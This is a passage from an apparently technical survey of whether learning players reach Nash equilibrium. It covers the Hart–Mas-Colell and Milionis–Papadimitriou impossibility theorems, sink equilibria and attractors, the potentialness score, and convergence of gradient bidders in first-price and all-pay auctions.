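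The 63% figure also assumes that players' payoffs are unrelated. Johnston and colleagues give every possible ranking of outcomes equal weight, and they acknowledge that this makes potential games almost nonexistent in their count, even though such games are a sensible model of congestion. Sharply competitive games get just as little weight. This can matter a lot. In the count of zero-sum games by Karelas and colleagues, fewer than one in 9,000 games with two players and ten actions each has a pure equilibrium.

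### How long the search takes

The connectivity theorem does not limit how long convergence may take. Johnston and colleagues leave that question open but say in a footnote that they expect best response with inertia to take exponentially long.

A rough calculation suggests how long settling could take. With 30 players and two actions each, there are $2^{30}$ joint actions, or about 1.07 billion. A random game has one pure equilibrium on average. Suppose there is exactly one, a randomly chosen player moves each turn, and play wanders roughly evenly over the joint actions until it hits the equilibrium. The equilibrium has 30 neighbours, each differing from it in one player's action. Play is at one of these neighbours in about 30 of every $2^{30}$ turns, and the player who needs to switch is chosen one time in 30. So play takes about $2^{30}$ turns to reach the equilibrium. This is only a heuristic,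 because real paths don't spread evenly over the joint actions, but it agrees with the exponential growth that Johnston and colleagues expect.

At one move per second, a billion moves take about 34 years. Trading programs that together made a thousand moves per second would need about 12 days, provided nobody's payoffs changed in the meantime. With ten more players, they would need about 35 years.

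## Impossibility theorems, and predicting sets of outcomes instead of points

Every learning rule described so far fails to settle in some games, which leaves open whether a better rule could reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Two theorems, published twenty years apart, limit what such a rule could do. Both are narrower than they sound, but they have helped persuade some researchers to predict the region of strategies where play will stay instead of a single point.

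### Players who ignore one another's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, best-response dynamics and replicator dynamics are all uncoupled. The restriction fits most software agents, since a bidding program may have access to its rivals' bids but rarely to what winning is worth to them.

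Without the restriction, a rule could in principle compute the equilibrium from everybody's payoffs and move straight towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games that have exactly one. Their rules are deterministic differential equations, so time is continuous and the direction of movement depends only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell also require that small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially.

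One version of the proof uses Jordan's game, which has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player picks each action half the time. The proof then assumes, for contradiction, that some uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium.

1. Player 1's equilibrium probability is the one that makes player 3 indifferent. A small change to player 3's payoffs therefore moves it from 0.5 to, say, 0.51, and leaves the other two players at 0.5.
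2. In the changed game, (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) is the equilibrium, so the rule must keep player 1 still there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must move player 1 in the same way in both. Player 1 therefore also stays still at (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game, where 0.51 is wrong.
4. The same goes for any probability near 0.5 and for the other two players. A player who strays alone has no tendency to return.

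Near the equilibrium, a matrix describes how fast each player's strategy changes in response to every player's strategy. By step 4, every entry on the matrix's diagonal is zero. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which here are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. That sum would be negative if all deviations died out, but it is zero, so the rule fails.

This argument does not assume that players try to earn more. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the obstacle is missing information, and that earlier failures such as Shapley's depended less on the players' particular way of responding than people thought. Uncoupled rules do work in some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. They can also reach correlated equilibria in games generally. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not quite seriously,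 a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players learn.

### Rules that escape the theorem

Researchers later got further by dropping one or more of the assumptions. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell published an uncoupled rule that works in rounds, uses chance, and reaches approximate equilibria almost surely. Chance lets players keep experimenting until they find strategies that nobody wants to change.

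*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed level of accuracy, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players to reach an approximate equilibrium, even when each player has only two actions. Any uncoupled rule that has to work in every game will therefore be slow in some of them, so the billion-step searches in random games were not just a weakness of one crude rule.

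Adding memory to a learning rule can also help it reach equilibrium. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) study rules that carry extra variables, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading. They report that an earlier rule of this kind reaches the equilibrium in the game Hart and Mas-Colell used, while remaining uncoupled, deterministic and continuous. They also prove that if a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, then under a mild regularity condition some uncoupled rule with memory converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points.

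But no such rule works for all games. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games in which any rule that is stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. Choosing the right rule therefore requires some of the information about the game that uncoupled players lack. Some equilibria are also hardly worth reaching. Their earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023), shows that a learning rule must be internally unstable to reach the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. In the opera-and-football game, that is the equilibrium in which the couple often go to different events.

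### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, let the players know everything, including one another's payoffs. They ask only that the rule be deterministic, that it depend continuously on the current strategies and on nothing else, and that it leave players where they are at any Nash equilibrium. They prove that in some games no such rule converges, on a demanding definition of convergence. Their example is a game that Kohlberg and Mertens devised in the 1980s:

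| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the game's nine cells are Nash equilibria, and they form a cycle from (1, 1) to (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1). Each step changes one player's action, and that player earns the same either way, so any mixture of the two actions is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form an unbroken loop with six sides.

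The proof imagines a rubber sheet stretched across this loop, with the loop as its edge. This is possible because the space of all strategy pairs is a solid block. We then apply the learning rule to every point of the sheet. The edge stays where it is, because the players don't move at an equilibrium. If the rule converges in the required sense, the whole sheet eventually lies inside a thin tube around the loop. But a sheet with the loop as its edge can't fit inside that tube without tearing. A continuous rule can't tear the sheet, so it can't converge in this sense.

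The argument works only if the whole sheet arrives together, which the definition of convergence guarantees. The definition requires a single quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. Milionis and colleagues illustrate how strict this is with a disc in which every interior point drifts straight up and slows to a stop at the rim. A point just inside the bottom crosses the entire disc to reach the top. Because the rim is connected, a Lyapunov function would need the same value at the bottom and the top, yet it would also have to fall all the way across, which is impossible. The example therefore doesn't count as convergence to the rim, even though all play ends there.

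Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, return to the theorem, which two of them had helped to prove. They point out that the simple rule of picking an equilibrium and heading straight for it reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The 2023 paper's informal summary, that play must fail to converge from certain starting points, is therefore stronger than its theorem. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, this rule behaves like the drift on the disc, and players who start very close to one equilibrium may travel a long way to another. The theorem does establish that under any rule of this kind, tiny disturbances can dislodge play from some equilibria in the loop.

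### What "incomplete as predictors" covers

The exact theorem also depends on the ties. Games with such ties are called *degenerate*, and a game with randomly drawn payoffs has no such ties, with probability one. Milionis and colleagues prove that in every nondegenerate game, the rule of moving straight toward a chosen equilibrium meets even their strict definition.

Their second version covers approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), computes that the approximate equilibria of the same game form a thickened loop that keeps its hole up to an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Small changes to the payoffs don't close the hole, so the proof covers a set of games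 with *positive measure*, meaning that randomly drawn payoffs have a nonzero chance of producing such a game.

This seemingly stronger result also needs a stronger assumption, as the published paper acknowledges: the players must stop at every approximate equilibrium. Real learners have no reason to stop there, since a player who can still gain 0.02 will usually keep adjusting. In nearly all of these games, the straight-line rule would take the players through the approximate equilibria to an exact one.

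The preprint concludes that Nash equilibria are "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long term behavior". This follows in one sense, because there are games in which, whichever deterministic rule without memory the players use, the equilibria leave out some of the states that play can keep returning to under tiny disturbances. The theorem doesn't show how common such games are, or whether a particular rule fails in a particular auction. It doesn't apply to rules that use chance, and it extends to rules with memory only under further assumptions. The simulations on random games are better evidence of how often learning fails to settle.

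In ordinary games without ties, Biggar and colleagues think the obstacle to convergence is computation. A rule that heads straight for an equilibrium has to find one first, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. They conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game, unless equilibria are easy to compute. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, they prove this for two families of rules and for any rule with an easily computed Lyapunov function. The general case is open. A rule with quickly computable steps might need exponentially many of them, so its existence would not immediately give a fast algorithm for finding equilibria.

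### Why mixed equilibria do not attract

A more direct negative result applies to follow-the-regularized-leader, the rule that picks strategies from a running total of what each action would have earned. Abbadi and colleagues cite a theorem that no mixed equilibrium is both stable and attracting under this rule. Only *strict* equilibria are both, meaning pure equilibria in which every player would lose by switching.

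The reason is close to the one in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof. An action's running total grows at the rate the action currently earns, which depends on the opponents' play but not on the agent's own totals, so the diagonal is again zero. A cloud of nearby starting points in the space of running totals may therefore stretch and twist, but its volume never changes, so it can't shrink onto a mixed equilibrium. Play can still converge to a strict equilibrium because the totals there grow apart forever, which concentrates the probabilities at a corner even though the cloud keeps its volume.

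In matching pennies, the strategies therefore circle the equilibrium without getting closer. The argument requires that agents forget nothing. If agents give old payoffs less weight over time, the cloud shrinks continuously, which is how the short-memory players in random games could settle into random mixing.

### Following the arrows

In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) proposed forecasting where play ends up, even if that is not an equilibrium. The natural candidates are *attractors*. An attractor is a set of strategies that draws in all play starting close enough to it and contains no smaller set that does the same.

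Attractors are hard to find from the equations. Papadimitriou and Piliouras later suggested looking for them with the *preference graph*, which has a node for each pure joint action and an arrow for each change that benefits the player who makes it. This graph includes every improvement, whereas Johnston and colleagues drew arrows only for best responses. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of joint actions in which a path of arrows leads from any member to any other and no arrow leads out of the set. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a computer can find them all in time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table.

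In Shapley's game the six-cell loop is the only sink equilibrium. The zeros in the payoff table cause some ties, which Abbadi and colleagues avoid by using payoffs of 2 and 1 on the loop instead of 1 and 0, and giving both players 0 in the other three cells. Each cell on the loop then has exactly one outgoing arrow, to the next cell, and all the arrows from the other three cells lead into the loop.

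A set of cells *spans* the region of all strategy combinations that give positive probability only to cells in the set. This region serves as the forecast about mixed strategies. For Shapley's loop, it consists of the six edges between neighbouring cells, where at most one player is mixing at a time. That is a very narrow forecast, a loop in a four-dimensional space. With the original payoffs, the players' earnings total exactly 1 everywhere on the loop, so an observer can predict their joint earnings even without knowing which player will be ahead.

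### The conjecture and its refutation

Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one and that every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. In a stronger version of the conjecture, each attractor is exactly the region that its sink equilibrium spans. Both versions hold for zero-sum games and potential games.

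Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that both fail in general. Their three-player counterexample is built around a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the number of ones is odd and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching to 1, and then nobody gains by switching again, so no path of arrows leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

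Replicator dynamics can get there anyway, because all three players adjust together. If each starts with the same small probability $w$ of choosing 1, their probabilities stay equal and follow

$$\dot{w} = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so $w$ rises to one half and stops there. Any small push past that point sends it on to 1. An attractor must contain every point that play starting nearby can approach, so any attractor containing (0, 0, 0) must also contain the halfway point, and therefore (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou embed these eight cells in a larger game whose other arrows place (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in different sink equilibria, which then share one attractor. A more complicated construction gives the same result with two players.

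The crossing requires the three starting probabilities to be exactly equal. If they differ at all, the player with the highest one reaches one half first, the other two turn back, and play within these eight cells ends where the arrows lead, with a single player choosing 1. The example refutes the conjecture about attractors, but this exception would rarely make a forecast wrong.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which the forecast is right in two-player games. It concerns every two-by-two block of the payoff table that has exactly three cells inside the sink equilibrium. From the cell diagonally opposite the missing one, each player can move alone to one other cell of the block. If the two players' gains from these moves do not add up to more than zero in any such block, the region that the sink equilibrium spans is an attractor. In their later paper on limit cycles,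 they proved that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamics, however large or small the gains along it. The arrows alone are therefore enough to show that the sink equilibrium is an attractor in Shapley's and Jordan's games.

### When the size of the payoffs matters

Abbadi and colleagues ask the same question about the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family and find that part of the link to preferences holds for every rule in it. If a set of strategies is stable, no strictly profitable switch leads out of the pure joint actions it contains. The converse holds for *subgames*, which restrict each player to some of their actions and include every combination of those actions. If no arrow leads out of a subgame, the region it spans is stable and attracting.

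The converse can fail for other sets, as they show with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom. No arrow leads into back-left-bottom, and the other seven cells form the only sink equilibrium. So the forecast is that play settles where back-left-bottom has zero probability.

As long as player 3 stays at the top, players 1 and 2 are playing matching pennies. Suppose each is choosing evenly between their two actions. Player 3's gain from moving to the bottom depends on what the others happen to choose:

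| Players 1 and 2 choose | Player 3's gain from moving to the bottom |
|---|---|
| Front, left | 10 |
| Front, right | 0 |
| Back, left | −1 |
| Back, right | −1 |

The arrow at back-left points to the top. But player 3 must choose without seeing what the others choose, and moving to the bottom gains 2 on average. So player 3 starts moving there while the other two are still mixing. This gives back-left-bottom a positive probability, and play leaves the predicted region. Unlike the crossing in the odd-number game, this doesn't need a perfectly balanced start, because player 3 gains by moving whenever the other two are mixing nearly evenly.

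Arrows describe what a player would want if the others' actions were fixed and known, and mixing players face averages. Abbadi and colleagues therefore add a condition on payoffs, *resilience to aggregate deviations*. Take any cell $\beta$ inside the set and any cell $\alpha$ outside it. Let each player in turn consider switching alone from $\beta$ to their own action in $\alpha$, and add up the gains:

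$$\Phi(\beta,\alpha) = \sum_i \big[u_i(\alpha_i,\beta_{-i}) - u_i(\beta)\big].$$

Here $u_i(\alpha_i, \beta_{-i})$ is what player $i$ earns by making the switch while the others stay at $\beta$. If the sum is never positive and no arrow leads out of the set, the region the set spans is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. If the sum is always negative, the region is also an attractor for a wider class of follow-the-regularized-leader rules.

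In Shapley's game with the tie-free payoffs, the sums are all 0, −1 or −2, so the loop passes the test for replicator dynamics. In the three-player game, with front-left-top as the inside cell and back-left-bottom as the outside one, player 1 would lose 1, player 2 has nothing to change and player 3 would gain 10. The total is 9, which is positive, so the region is not an attractor. If the 10 is replaced with a 1, every arrow in the game stays the same, but none of the seven inside cells gives a positive sum, so the region becomes an attractor. The players' preferences alone therefore can't determine whether the region is an attractor.

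The condition is easy to check from a payoff table. It is sufficient but not necessary for stability, and Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a stable subgame that does not satisfy it.

### How much such forecasts exclude

In matching pennies, the arrows of the preference graph form a cycle through all four cells, so the only sink equilibrium is the entire game. Abbadi and colleagues prove that whenever the whole preference graph is connected in this way, the replicator dynamics have no attractor smaller than the full strategy space. The sink equilibrium therefore rules out no outcomes. The Nash equilibrium is more useful here because it at least gives the long-run average.

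Play can be predictable even when the forecast rules nothing out. Abbadi and colleagues show four games with identical arrows that differ in a single payoff. None has an attractor smaller than the whole space, yet play ends up in different places depending on the game. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two actions for one player and three for the other, in which one of the three is always worse than another. Under replicator dynamics, the probability of the worse action falls toward zero from every start in which all actions have some probability, so play ends in the two-by-two game that remains without it. The graph is still connected, and the forecast includes everything. This happens because the definition of an attractor also covers starts in which the better action has probability zero, and replicator dynamics keep that probability at zero.

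Large random games with many players and few actions produce both extremes. In the roughly 63% that have a pure equilibrium, the connectivity theorem of Johnston and colleagues implies that the sink equilibria are nearly always just the pure equilibria. These games have about 1.6 pure equilibria on average, so with 30 players and two actions each, the forecast picks out one or two joint actions from about a billion. It doesn't predict when play will reach them. In the other 37%, every joint action has an arrow out, and the theorem's huge cluster of mutually reachable joint actions suggests that a single sink equilibrium contains almost every joint action in the game.

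When a game has several sink equilibria, a forecaster also needs to know how likely each one is. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe the ideal forecast as a function that turns a probability distribution over starting points into one over outcomes. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei et al., 2019) is a practical step toward this. It ranks game-playing programs by modelling how a population using them would evolve, without computing a Nash equilibrium.

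The simplest way to get probabilities from the graph is a random walk. At each step, a randomly chosen player who can gain by switching does so. The walk ends up in a sink equilibrium, and the share of time it spends in each cell is that cell's forecast probability. In Shapley's game, the walk spends a sixth of its time in each cell of the loop. Fictitious play never settles into these shares, because it stays in each successive cell for longer.

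## Single-item auctions: why learning often settles

Pangallo and colleagues left open whether real games with many actions resemble random ones, in which learners often cycle. Single-item auctions are the best-documented case where the resemblance fails. A bidder may have hundreds of possible bids, yet simulated learners reach equilibrium in most standard formats. This matters commercially because online advertising markets sell space by auction and buyers routinely leave the bidding to software.

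### Auction rules and the equilibrium bid

In each auction below, the highest bidder gets the item. In a *first-price auction* the winner pays their own bid, and in a *second-price auction* the winner pays the highest losing bid. In an *all-pay auction* every bidder, including the losers, pays their own bid, much as rival firms all bear the cost of a race for one patent.

A bidder's *value* is what the item is worth to them, and the winner of a first- or second-price auction earns that value minus the price. Bidding one's full value is always a best response in a second-price auction, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. In a first-price auction, a winner who bid their full value would earn nothing, so bidders have to bid less. How much less depends on how they expect their rivals to bid.

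Suppose there are $n$ bidders who know only their own values, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An equilibrium is then a bidding rule for each player, with a bid for every possible value, from which nobody gains by departing. Economists call this a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, give the rule for the first-price auction:

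$$b(v) = \frac{n-1}{n}\,v.$$

To check the rule, suppose that all the rivals follow it. A bid of $b$ beats a rival whose value is below $nb/(n-1)$, so the probability of beating all $n-1$ rivals is proportional to $b^{n-1}$. The expected payoff is therefore proportional to $(v-b)\,b^{n-1}$, which is highest when $(n-1)(v-b) = b$. Solving for $b$ gives the rule. Each bidder offers half their value when there are two bidders and 90% of it when there are ten.

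### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

One explanation of why learners find such equilibria starts with potential games. In these games, whenever one player switches strategy alone, that player's gain equals the change in a single function shared by all players. Such a function exists exactly when the switching players' gains add up to zero around every closed loop of single-player switches. A two-by-two game has only one loop to check, through its four cells.

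In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 to Column if they don't. The loop below starts from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from Row showing heads and Column showing tails in matching pennies.

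| Move | Gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Gain in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Row switches | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Column switches | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Row switches back | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Column switches back | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| **Total** | **0** | **8** |

The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has a potential function, which can be 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. Learners who keep increasing it end at mutual defection, so a game can be very easy to learn and still end badly for the players. Matching pennies has no potential function, because the function would have to rise by 2 four times in a row and still return to its starting value.

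Most games are somewhere between these two. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that every finite game splits in exactly one way into three parts. The *nonstrategic* part consists of payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect, so it doesn't influence what anyone does. The *potential* part is a potential game and captures the players' common interest. The *harmonic* part captures their conflict. At each joint action in the harmonic part, the gains and losses from all single-player switches cancel out. Matching pennies is purely harmonic, since at every cell one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2.

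The two strategic parts affect learners differently. Potential games always have a pure equilibrium, but harmonic games almost never do. In a harmonic game, it is always an equilibrium for every player to mix evenly over all their actions.

### Games that are almost potential games

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) prove in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that play ends near equilibrium if a game is close enough to a potential game. They measure the distance $\delta$ between the two games as the largest difference in any player's gain from any single switch. One randomly chosen player moves at a time, and switches either to a best response or to a random action that improves on the current one. After some finite time, play stays among joint actions from which no player can gain more than $\delta h$ by switching, where $h$ is the number of joint actions.

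The proof uses the loop test. If play keeps returning to a joint action that isn't a pure equilibrium, that joint action lies on a loop of at most $h$ profitable switches. In the nearby potential game, the gains around that loop add up to zero. Each gain differs by at most $\delta$ between the two games, so the gains in the actual game add up to at most $\delta h$. Since they are all positive, each gain is at most $\delta h$.

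The players may therefore keep cycling, but the theorem implies that none of them can gain much by switching at any step. This is consistent with Pangallo and colleagues' finding that slight changes to a potential game disproportionately increase failures to converge, since their simulations measure whether play stops rather than how much players could gain by switching.

The bound is weak in games with many actions. If two bidders can each choose from 21 bids, there are 441 joint actions. If the item is worth 1 and the auction is within 0.01 of a potential game, the theorem guarantees only that nobody can gain more than 4.41, which exceeds the item's value. The theorem also requires players to move one at a time, whereas bidding programs often update simultaneously.

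Being close to a game in which learners settle doesn't guarantee that they will settle, either. In a two-by-two example from the paper, play settles when one payoff is slightly above zero. When that payoff is slightly below zero, play follows a four-step cycle, and one of the steps raises a player's payoff by 2. The gains over those four steps add up to about 4 in both versions, so neither is close to a potential game.

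### Potentialness

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the decomposition into a score. List every possible single-player switch and the mover's gain from it, and split those gains into their potential and harmonic parts. The size of each part is the square root of its sum of squares. Then

$$\text{potentialness} = \frac{\text{size of potential part}}{\text{size of potential part} + \text{size of harmonic part}}.$$

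The score is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. Shapley's game scores 0.36, and versions of Jordan's game score between 0 and 0.5. One version of the opera-and-football game scores 0.94.

In a two-by-two game, the harmonic part is the average gain per step around the loop. Suppose we change matching pennies so that Row earns 2 instead of losing 1 when Row shows tails and Column shows heads. The gains around the loop become 2, 2, −1 and 2, with an average of 1.25. The harmonic part is therefore 1.25 at every step, and the potential part is the remainder, which is 0.75, 0.75, −2.25 and 0.75. The harmonic part has size 2.5 and the potential part about 2.6, so the potentialness is 0.51. Tails is now better for Row whatever Column shows, and Column's best reply is heads, so learners settle on that outcome.

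Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of players and actions they studied. The average and spread of potentialness both fell as they added players or actions, so almost all large random games have middling potentialness. This is consistent with larger random games having more cycles.

They then ran *online mirror descent*, a rule from the follow-the-regularized-leader family that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could improve their payoff by more than one part in a hundred million. Learners rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and usually converged in games above 0.6. The convergence rates come only from games with a strict pure equilibrium, the only kind of equilibrium that can attract learners using this rule, so they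 overstate how often learners settle in random games as a whole.

### Where auctions fall on the scale

Bichler and colleagues divided the range of possible bids into equal steps and computed the score for two bidders who know each other's values. First- and second-price auctions scored much higher than all-pay auctions. So did the *Tullock contest*, in which everyone pays and a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. Learners settled in all of these except the all-pay auction.

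An auction's potentialness levelled off as the steps between bids became finer, whereas adding actions to random games lowers it. This is good evidence that having many actions doesn't by itself make a game hard to learn when neighbouring actions usually earn similar amounts, as they do in an auction.

First- and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. Switching from first-price to second-price rules refunds the winner the difference between the two highest bids and gives the losers nothing. For every bidder, this refund equals the highest bid overall minus the highest bid among their rivals. The first term is the same for everybody, so it acts as a potential function. The second is nonstrategic because the bidder can't affect it. The switch therefore changes only the potential and nonstrategic parts. The conflict in both auctions comes from the rule that the highest bidder takes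 everything. The Tullock contest softens that rule, which helps to explain its high score.

However, there is no universal threshold of potentialness above which learners converge. Bichler and colleagues built new games by blending each auction's potential and harmonic parts in different proportions, and ran learners from 100 random starting points. In every family of blends, the learners began to converge when a strict pure equilibrium appeared, but this happened at a different potentialness in each family.

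Two-by-two games show how imprecise the score is. A short calculation from the definition shows that a two-by-two game scoring below about 0.37 never has a strict pure equilibrium, and one scoring above about 0.63 always has a pure equilibrium, ties aside. A game scoring between those values may or may not have one. If Row wins 19 instead of 1 when both players show heads in the original matching pennies, the game scores 0.55. That is higher than the modified game in which learners settled, yet this game still has no pure equilibrium and learners never settle. Potentialness is therefore a useful first check, but anyone who can compute it from a full payoff table can look for strict pure equilibria directly.

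### Why private values tame the all-pay auction

Suppose two bidders in an all-pay auction bid whole numbers for an item that both know is worth 10 to each of them. If one bids 3, the other does best by bidding 4, for a profit of 6. They keep outbidding each other until one bids 9. The other can no longer profit by winning and may as well bid nothing. But then a bid of 1 would be enough to win, so the leader drops to 1 and the bidding starts to climb again.

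If any bid is allowed, in equilibrium both players bid uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and neither makes a profit on average. Because this equilibrium is mixed, follow-the-regularized-leader learners can't settle on it.

Private values change this. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only that bidder knows it. If a rival with value $x$ bids $x^2/2$, then matching that bid costs $x^2/2$ and wins with probability $x$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore chooses $x$ to maximize $vx - x^2/2$, which gives $x = v$. Both players can follow this rule in equilibrium without randomizing, because neither knows the other's value and so neither can predict the other's bid.

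Bichler and colleagues found the same pattern in small auctions with two bidders, four possible bids and up to four possible values. They treated each bidding rule as one action. Keeping only rules in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid left at most 35 per player. Potentialness rose with the number of possible values in every type of auction they tested. The rise was large in the all-pay auction, where a pure equilibrium existed with two or four values and the learners converged to it.

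The all-pay auction also has a proof that doesn't depend on potentialness. Bürgermeister and colleagues cite a 2024 result that, with continuous private values, the auction's only coarse correlated equilibrium is its Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The record of play under any no-regret rule must therefore approach something close to that equilibrium when bid increments are small enough.

### Gradient learners in first-price auctions

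A *gradient learner* changes its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff fastest. Researchers usually prove that such learners settle by showing that the game is *monotone*, which roughly means that the agents' combined adjustments never push two sets of strategies further apart. The weaker *Minty condition* requires only that these adjustments never point away from the equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) shows that neither first- nor second-price auctions are monotone, and that the first-price auction fails the Minty condition even when bidders' values are uniformly distributed. Gradient learners still converged in both auctions in its simulations.

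A simple case shows what draws them to the equilibrium. Two bidders have uniform private values between 0 and 1, and both currently bid a fraction $u$ of their value. A bidder with value $v$ considers raising their bid slightly. The increase costs them extra whenever they would have won anyway, which happens with probability $v$. It also wins some auctions that they would have lost. The rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and $u$, so each unit of increase adds $1/u$ to the chance of winning, and each extra win is worth $v - uv$. The net gain per unit is

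$$-v + \frac{v - uv}{u} = v\,\frac{1-2u}{u}.$$

This is positive when $u$ is below one half and negative when it is above. Both bidders therefore move towards bidding half their value, which is the equilibrium.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* that the bidders' strategies themselves converge, not merely their average. The result holds for any number of bidders and nearly any starting rule in which higher values don't lead to lower bids, including one where everyone bids zero. From that zero start, with two bidders and uniform values, the largest error in the bids falls at least as fast as $\tfrac12 e^{-4t}$, where $t$ is learning time.

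Their proof also shows how learners can settle when the Minty condition fails. That condition concerns the sum of squared bid errors over all possible values, which can grow for a while even while the largest single error keeps shrinking.

Convergence can be very slow with many bidders. The guaranteed bound on the error falls exponentially with time $t$ for two bidders, but only like $t^{-1/(n-2)}$ for $n \geq 3$. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about ten times as long with three bidders, and about a hundred million times as long with ten. Convergence is slowest for bidders with low values, who hardly ever win and so have little incentive to correct their bids. Their errors might barely affect the seller's revenue.

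The theorem requires all bidders to share one strategy and update it identically, as copies of one program do when they train against each other. Rival firms' programs start with different strategies and see different data. The paper leaves open whether they would also converge.

### What gradient learners cannot regret

Another approach is to determine which kinds of regret the record of play rules out. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by committing to one fixed action, but in first-price auctions this condition is often too weak to be informative. Bürgermeister and colleagues report that if high values are more common than low ones, the coarse correlated equilibria can include outcomes far from the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, however small the steps between bids.

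Gradient learners satisfy stricter conditions. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, study agents that move their probabilities in the direction of higher payoffs and then return to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In the long run, such an agent couldn't have gained by revising its past play in either of two ways:

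- It picks a group of actions and replaces each use of them with a random action from outside the group.
- It arranges some actions in a ring and replaces each use of one with either of its two neighbours, chosen by a coin toss.

A distribution over joint actions that passes both tests for every player is a *semicoarse correlated equilibrium*. When the group contains every action but one, the first test is the ordinary commitment test, so every semicoarse correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse doesn't hold. The extra conditions don't rule out all cycles, since spending equal time on each of the six cells of Shapley's cycle passes both tests.

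Bürgermeister and colleagues extended the idea to private values and used it to test first-price auctions with two bidders. They divided values and bids into equal steps and used a computer to search for the semicoarse equilibrium farthest from the Bayes–Nash equilibrium. They focused on cases where coarse equilibria are uninformative. In one, a bidder's chance of having a value below $v$ is $v^2$, so high values are more common and the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. With $k$ steps, the squared distance to the farthest semicoarse equilibrium was roughly $1/(10k)$, which implies a typical error in the bids of at most about 0.07 with 20 steps and 0.06 with 30. The average play of gradient learners must approach the set of semicoarse equilibria, so it must also end up near the Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

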